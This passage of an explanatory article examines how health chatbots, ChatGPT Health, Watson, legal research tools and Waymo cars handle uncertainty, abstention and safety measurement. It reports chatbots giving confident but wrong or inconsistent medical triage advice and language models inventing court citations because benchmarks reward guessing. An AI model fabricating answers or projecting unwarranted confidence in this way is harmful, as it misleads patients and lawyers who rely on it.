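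Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The scoring explains some of this loss, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants listed only 1.33, so shortening the list could remove the correct one. But participants also chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. About 34 percent of the chatbots' suggestions were correct, compared with 39 percent of the conditions that participants kept.

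The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbots correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Users have no way to notice such inconsistency because each sees only one conversation. One participant explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

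The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were ill. Someone with a real headache can check for a stiff neck when asked, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, so it isn't clear which way the artificial setting biased the results. The comparison was also demanding, because British participants in the control group could consult a good free medical website.

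All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do better too. The 2026 tests of newer chatbots described next can't show this, because they used written cases without human participants.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care, known as triage, beginning two days after the launch. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient reported an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included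 a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 responses.

For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers. In half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

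Among cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well on those of middling urgency and badly on the most and least urgent. It was right in 93.0 percent of responses when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9 percent when the patient needed one within two days. For patients who could stay at home, it was right in only 35.2 percent, usually because it recommended an unnecessary appointment. In emergencies, it was right in 31 of 64 responses (48.4 percent), and in the other 33 it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

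News coverage focused on this last figure, which is based on 64 responses to only four cases, covering two illnesses: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results, where ChatGPT Health treated some of the milder numbers as reassuring. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it never recommended too little urgency. The 52 percent failure rate therefore describes two conditions that become dangerous as they progress, and can't be generalized to all emergencies.

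Information that should have had little or no effect also changed the responses. In cases with two acceptable answers, a misleading comment from a friend or relative raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, although nearly all of these stayed within the acceptable range. A more worrying result involved a man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. When his message did not include test results, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner for a suicide crisis line in all 16 responses. When it included normal blood test results, which do not measure suicide risk, the banner never appeared.

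OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access so far, but Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the product had reached millions.

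An independent study supports part of this objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases, without the variants, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer and prohibited clarifying questions, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17 percent of responses to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. It fell to 21 percent when they sent the same rewritten messages but asked for a single letter.

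Much of this variation comes from how the researchers scored the answers. When the ketoacidosis case came without test results, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The two language models that graded the answers often classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a failure. A physician who reviewed two of the free-text answers to the disputed emergency cases considered them safe. About 60 percent of all free-text answers were conditional in this way, and 37 percent asked the patient at least one question.

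The critique also has limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician did the review. They also changed their minds about whether natural messages improve accuracy. An earlier experiment with their own 17 scenarios had suggested a gain of 6.4 percentage points, but on the original 60 cases, free-text answers to natural messages scored about 3 points lower than the exam format.

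OpenAI's objection is less reassuring because conversations are not known to repair these errors. The Oxford participants could talk to their chatbots for as long as they liked, and important facts were still left out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed a test in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers, and called it the most important missing experiment in this field.

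### One missing fact

An invented conversation, based on the ketoacidosis case, shows the effect such a question can have. A 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes, who has been urinating often, writes, "I've felt sick since yesterday and I'm really thirsty. I can keep small sips of water down. What should I do?" He doesn't mention his diabetes, because he has had it for years and assumes he has caught a stomach bug. He also leaves out the urination, which he blames on all the water he has been drinking.

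The chatbot replies that the most likely cause is a stomach infection. It suggests resting, taking small drinks regularly, and seeing a doctor if he feels no better in two days. Following this advice could kill him, although it is sensible for most people who would send that message.

The chatbot should have asked whether he had any long-term illnesses or took regular medicine. If he had answered "type 1 diabetes", the same symptoms would have pointed to a possible emergency, and the chatbot could have told him to check his glucose and ketones immediately. Even then, he would have had to act on the reply. If the reply had listed a stomach infection first and ketoacidosis third, he might have remembered only the explanation he already believed.

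### Written cases, simulated patients and benchmarks

In a written case, the author has already done much of this work. The ketoacidosis case states that the man has type 1 diabetes, so the model doesn't need to get that information from him. Written cases also tend to give exact durations and organised histories, which few patients provide. These cases are useful for testing whether a model has the necessary knowledge, and they let researchers change one detail at a time, as with the blood tests in the suicide case.

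Simulated patients can add conversation to a chatbot test, but they were a poor substitute for real people when Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3 percent, much better than real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores for choosing the level of care were only weakly related to real participants' scores, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

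One likely reason is that the simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and relays it fairly completely. It is also a language model, so it can follow a long reply that would confuse a worried person. Developers could instruct simulated patients to forget things or misunderstand, but they would first need data from real conversations to know which mistakes to imitate.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items that developers use to compare models, leave out even more. MedQA, the most widely used in medicine, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the illnesses in their scenarios. The models usually exceeded the pass mark of about 60 percent. In several cases, though, a model scored above 80 percent on questions about an illness while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered correctly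 in the trial.

HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark, is closer to ordinary use. It grades a model's free-text reply to a written conversation against criteria set by physicians, and it includes emergency triage. A high score is good evidence that the reply contains what a doctor would want. But the patient's side of the conversation is fixed in advance, so the score can't show what a real patient would leave out or whether they would follow the advice.

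Current models make mistakes even on complete written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are well below the 52 percent for ChatGPT Health, but the cases were different, so the gap is weak evidence of progress.

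### An adviser for clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence of benefit comes from a system that avoids many of these problems. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, one of the models from the Oxford trial, but the clinical officer doesn't have to think of a question. The software sends the visit notes to the model at set points and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red signal, so the tool can catch some omissions before they affect the diagnosis.

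*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. This amounts to one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits.

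The patients themselves reported little difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The physicians had judged only the written notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

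Penda had to work to get even this result. During the first month, clinicians often didn't correct the problems that red warnings flagged. Managers then coached the clinicians and told each one how they compared with colleagues, and the clinicians began to act on more of the warnings.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, later reported a trial designed mainly to measure patients' health. It was published on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, then checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control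 group (2.0 percent).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate reversed, to 23 percent lower odds of failure in the AI group. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort the raw comparison. Either result could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

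The documented quality of care improved again, and clinical officers with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But trained users also had trouble with the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated about 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent, and the experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

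Agweyu and colleagues estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Some benefits might also take longer than two weeks to appear. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her notice a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A child with an undetected heart defect may seem well for months, so a 14-day check could easily have missed the difference the tool made.

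## Knowing when not to answer or not to drive on

A chatbot that receives an incomplete question can ask for the missing fact or say it doesn't know instead of guessing. Declining to answer when confidence is too low is called abstention. A system can abstain well only if it can reliably estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong, which even a highly accurate system may not be able to do.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A question-answering system that always claims 40 percent confidence and is right 40 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, while one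 that always claims 99 percent and is right 90 percent of the time is badly calibrated.

That last system still couldn't help choose which questions to skip, because its confidence never varies. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrated this with two imaginary systems that both get 40 percent of all questions right. One has perfect confidence estimates, so if it attempts only the half of the questions where its confidence is highest, it gets 80 percent of those right. The other's confidence is unrelated to correctness, so it gets 40 percent of the questions it attempts right, however few it attempts. IBM's older system got 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right overall, and 47 percent right among the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest.

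### How Watson decided whether to buzz

As Murdock and Tesauro describe in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, the software multiplied each of a candidate's evidence scores (x) by its weight (w) and added up the results, along with a constant:

*E = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*

It then converted the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

*confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))*

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent, and −2 gives 12 percent. The weights came from training on 25,000 old clues. The team also tried neural networks and other more complicated methods, but this formula consistently worked best.

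Watson usually buzzed only when its confidence was above about 50 percent. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) explains why. On an ordinary clue, a right answer adds the clue's value D to the player's score and a wrong answer subtracts it. With confidence p, the expected gain is pD − (1 − p)D, or (2p − 1)D, which is positive only when p is above one half. The team's later simulations favoured a somewhat lower threshold early in the game, because staying silent gives opponents a chance to score. But the team thought the more cautious threshold might have been wise, because Watson was slightly overconfident around 50 percent and its wrong answers there often revealed the right one to opponents.

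Near the end of a game, the best confidence threshold could be very different. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last regular clue, which was worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The best threshold was zero, because a right answer would have secured the game and a wrong one would have left Watson no worse off than not answering. In another situation, with $2,000 at stake, the threshold was 12 percent when Watson was just behind the leading opponent and 65 percent when it was just ahead. Because the threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake, anyone who moves such a system from a quiz to a hospital has to set a new one, even if the confidence estimates remain accurate.

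### The Toronto answer

Watson answered "Toronto" in Final Jeopardy!, the last clue of a game, which players must answer. Mind Matters (2019) quotes the writer Stephen Baker, who reported that Watson's confidence was 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago, the correct answer. Rashid (2011), in *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, put the confidence in Toronto at about 30 percent. Both figures for Toronto are well below Watson's usual threshold, so Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue.

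According to Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?*, Ferrucci thought Watson probably hadn't determined that the city had to be American. He explained in Channel Insider's *IBM’s Watson Supercomputer Beats Humans at Jeopardy!* (2011) that the software gave little weight to category names and that several American towns are also named Toronto.

Watson's confidence estimate had worked, although viewers remembered the answer as a blunder. Baker wrote that the team had considered letting Watson reply that it didn't know, then decided to let it guess. Guessing was correct under the rules, because a player who leaves the last clue blank loses the bet, just like one who answers wrongly. Watson had bet only $947, but players bet after seeing the category and before seeing the clue, so the small sum reflected the category and the state of the game. The five question marks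 were Watson's only way to signal low confidence in this answer.

### When guessing pays

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, silence scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. A system with confidence p can expect to score

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. Answering is therefore better than staying silent only when confidence exceeds t. The table shows the expected score from answering for a system that is 60 percent confident.

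| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

An ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue corresponds to t = 0.5, which is why Watson's threshold was near 50 percent. With t = 0, even a guess at 1 percent confidence has a positive expected score, so a system designed to maximize its score should never abstain.

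### Why chatbots guess

Most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give credit only for correct answers. On those nine, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply with some invented details. Kalai and colleagues argued that developers end up encouraging hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, because they tune their models to do well on these benchmarks.

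In one example, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper traces such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Nobody can infer a person's birthday from other facts about them, so a model can get it right only if the date was in that text. Some birthdays appear there many times and others only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala had proved an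 earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Good calibration alone does not stop a language model from hallucinating. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can correctly assign a probability of 1/365 to every date and still print one of them, because it is built to produce text. Watson had a separate rule that kept it from answering when its confidence was low. A language model needs something similar, and a crude version is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known questions and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be useless for most purposes.

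Later training could teach a model to abstain, but it can also damage calibration. The paper reprints OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training that rewards good replies) and less closely afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold and the penalty for mistakes. For example, the instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident. Some school exams already do something similar, and the American SAT used to. The researchers want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of hallucination would have little influence if all the popular tests still rewarded guessing.

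The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also identifies training on people's ratings as a cause, since it can reward confident replies whether or not they are correct. If so, new benchmark rules would solve only part of the problem. Three of the four authors on Kalai's paper worked at OpenAI, and blaming tests shared by the whole field is convenient for a company that decides what to reward in its own training.

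There are also practical objections, some of which the paper acknowledges. An invented drug dose and a slightly wrong date would lose the same number of points, although the dose could kill someone. The best penalty depends on who is asking and why, and a benchmark doesn't include that information, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. "I don't know" is often a worse reply than a partial answer or a question. A model's confidence can also be justified by what the user wrote, and its answer can still be wrong because the user left out a fact, as in the invented conversation about ketoacidosis.

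Models still seem to differ widely in this respect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares ten openly available models by their FC rate, apparently the share of cases in which a model commits to an answer when it should have abstained. At the lowest setting of the parameter that the researchers varied, the rate ranged from 12.7 percent for a Qwen model to 43.3 percent for a Gemma model. The larger model did better in four of the five families tested, but in the Ministral family the larger model's rate was 38.0 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for the smaller one. These are small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to leading chatbots. A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing to answer anything, so a low rate means little unless the model still answers the questions it can get right.

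### Invented court cases

The best-documented examples of the harm guessing can do come from lawyers. Legal citations give a name, a court and a date in a familiar format, which a language model can easily imitate. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and no suitable case exists, the chatbot should say so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York on June 22, 2023, lawyers had submitted citations that ChatGPT had made up, and the court fined them $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in its entry for the case.

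By the end of 2025, the database contained an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded 1,545 cases on June 4, 2026. By October 10 there were 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. The total had tripled in less than ten months, at a fairly steady pace of about five new cases a day.

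These counts don't measure how often chatbots invent citations. They leave out every false citation that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. The counts could have grown because of wider use, more alert judges or a more thorough search for cases. Still, they show that people were filing false citations even after three years of publicity following *Mata*. Judges have complained that these citations distract them from the merits of a case, which also affects people who never used the software.

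Connecting a model to a library of real cases reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with this feature hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained to guess will still tend to produce an answer. For a lawyer, a false citation is so much worse than an empty result that the confidence threshold for answering should be very high. A threshold of 99 percent would correspond to a penalty of 99 points for each mistake.

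### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car declines to act by stopping. The scoring rule gives silence a value of 0, which suits a quiz, but a stopped car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. If stopping costs s points, then driving on is the better choice when

*p > t − s(1 − t)*

where p is now the probability that driving on is safe. Take t = 0.75, so that a mistake costs 3 points. If stopping is harmless, the car should continue only when p is above 75 percent. If stopping costs 1 point, the threshold falls to 50 percent. If it costs 3 points, as much as the mistake, the threshold is zero and the car should never stop. Nobody can measure injuries and delays on such a simple scale, but the formula shows why "stop when unsure" can't be a safe rule everywhere.

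Medical advice needs the same correction, since a bare "I don't know" might harm someone with ketoacidosis almost as much as a wrong answer would.

The risk of stopping a self-driving car depends on where it stops and how many other cars are stopping at the same time. The risk is low on a wide shoulder and very high on a railway crossing, yet SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition allows a stop in a traffic lane. Moving out of the lane can be even more dangerous than stopping in it. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, then dragged her as it pulled over.

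On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point and described videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it proceeds. These checks make sense because a signal that looks dark might be hidden from the cameras, or a police officer might be directing traffic, as officers were at some intersections that day. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked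 well in smaller outages.

This time, a large part of the fleet reached dark traffic signals at once. The cars got through more than 7,000 of them, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer. In a hypothetical case, if staff could answer 60 requests a minute and 80 arrived, the queue would grow by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait ten minutes, even if each answer took only a moment to give. Waymo acknowledged that delayed responses had added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Its account doesn't include how many cars stopped or for how long.

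Each request might have been reasonable if only one car had made it. A brief wait at one intersection causes little disruption, but hundreds of waits can block a city, and software that assesses each car's situation separately will underestimate the disruption. Some of the stopped cars were also blocking other Waymo cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff might need to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

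Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It also began sending the whole fleet information about regional power failures so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police.

The extra information about blackouts should help a car interpret a dark signal as a power failure, raising its confidence without lowering the level it needs to proceed. But Waymo also said it was adjusting the confirmation checks to suit its larger fleet. If that means fewer checks, remote staff will have fewer chances to catch a car's mistakes. The loss might be small, since remote staff make mistakes too, but Waymo's account includes no data on how often a check had changed a car's decision.

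Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than a blackout because it could block roads with rubble while ambulances and fire engines were trying to get through. It could also bring down the mobile network, cutting the cars off from both remote staff and the new information about power failures.

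## How safe driverless cars are, and how that can be shown

The main argument for driverless cars is that they will injure and kill fewer people than human drivers do. Nobody could check this before the cars went into service, because serious crashes are very rare per mile. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet could therefore drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than the average driver.

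### Why test driving could not prove safety

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough. Let r be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

*(1 − r)ⁿ*

If this chance is only 5 percent, a company whose cars do complete n miles without a death can claim with 95 percent confidence that their true rate is below r. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

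*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)*

When r is very small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. Since ln(0.05) is about −3,

*n ≈ 3/r*

Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

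The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Either distance would show only that the cars are no worse than average, and showing that they are better takes much more driving.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
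|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A reply to RAND, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, pointed out that a car ten times as safe as human drivers could be shown to be safe much sooner, though it described the first cars as unlikely to be that good. The formula supports the argument. Over 275 million miles, cars 20 percent safer than people would have 2.4 deaths on average and only a 9 percent chance of none. Cars ten times as safe would have 0.3 deaths on average and a 74 percent chance of none.

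Companies could also count how often a test driver took over from the software. Takeovers are far more common than crashes, but they are a poor substitute. A takeover prevents the crash that researchers want to count, so engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. The count also depends on the driver and the route. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong. A company can lower its count by testing on quiet roads or by telling drivers to wait longer, which makes the results appear better but the tests more dangerous. The count also leaves out mistakes that the driver doesn't notice.

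Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations, staged tests and pilot services, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Waymo later simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its own software. According to Waymo, the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now. But reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, so much of the evidence had to come from cars already carrying passengers.

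### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Many of these miles had no passengers either. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in this table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

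| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Someone reported an injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 2 injury crashes that involved only one vehicle, compared with 72 expected, the largest proportional reduction for any type of injury crash. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The smallest proportional reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

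Three serious crashes are very few, but the difference from 58 is too large to be luck. The usual method for analyzing counts of rare events gives a range of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the true average, and even 8.8 is 85 percent below 58. The result therefore depends mainly on whether 58 is the right number for human drivers.

### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. The mileage data are annual averages, so the company doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

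The reported reduction in crashes depends heavily on location. Waymo's injury-crash rate is almost the same in Los Angeles (0.86 per million miles) and Atlanta (0.81). But the human benchmark is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.44 in Atlanta, so the reported reductions are 65 and 87 percent. An error in the benchmark could easily look like a difference in driving quality.

A second adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47 percent higher. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The correction relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Waymo doesn't apply a correction to serious-injury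 crashes or crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are on those two measures.

The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Usually only one of the vehicles in a crash is Waymo's, so a comparison with the crash rate would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

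Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Such a crash counts against Waymo if the police record a serious injury. This is fair because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

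*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article on the news site Understanding AI, examined reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's own possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

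One of the worst of these mistakes would not count in Waymo's comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two passengers complained of back pain.

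Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company leaves out crashes in which its car wasn't touched because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. The rule is the same for driverless cars and human drivers, but it may hide more of the harm from driverless cars if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

### Checks by outside researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published the most useful independent check in July 2026. The researchers began with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. These include incidents that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. In 41 percent of the vehicle crashes Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

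Waymo had raised the crash figures for human drivers to account for unreported crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead removed minor crashes from the figures for driverless cars. They merged 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents and excluded those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

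The researchers judged 22 percent of the crashes serious enough to include. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this rate is 68 percent below the human rate. People would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so the advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than 130 Waymo crashes.

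For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure despite the different method. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The second result is some evidence against the theory that Waymo's cars cause crashes by braking unexpectedly, although it doesn't rule out individual cases.

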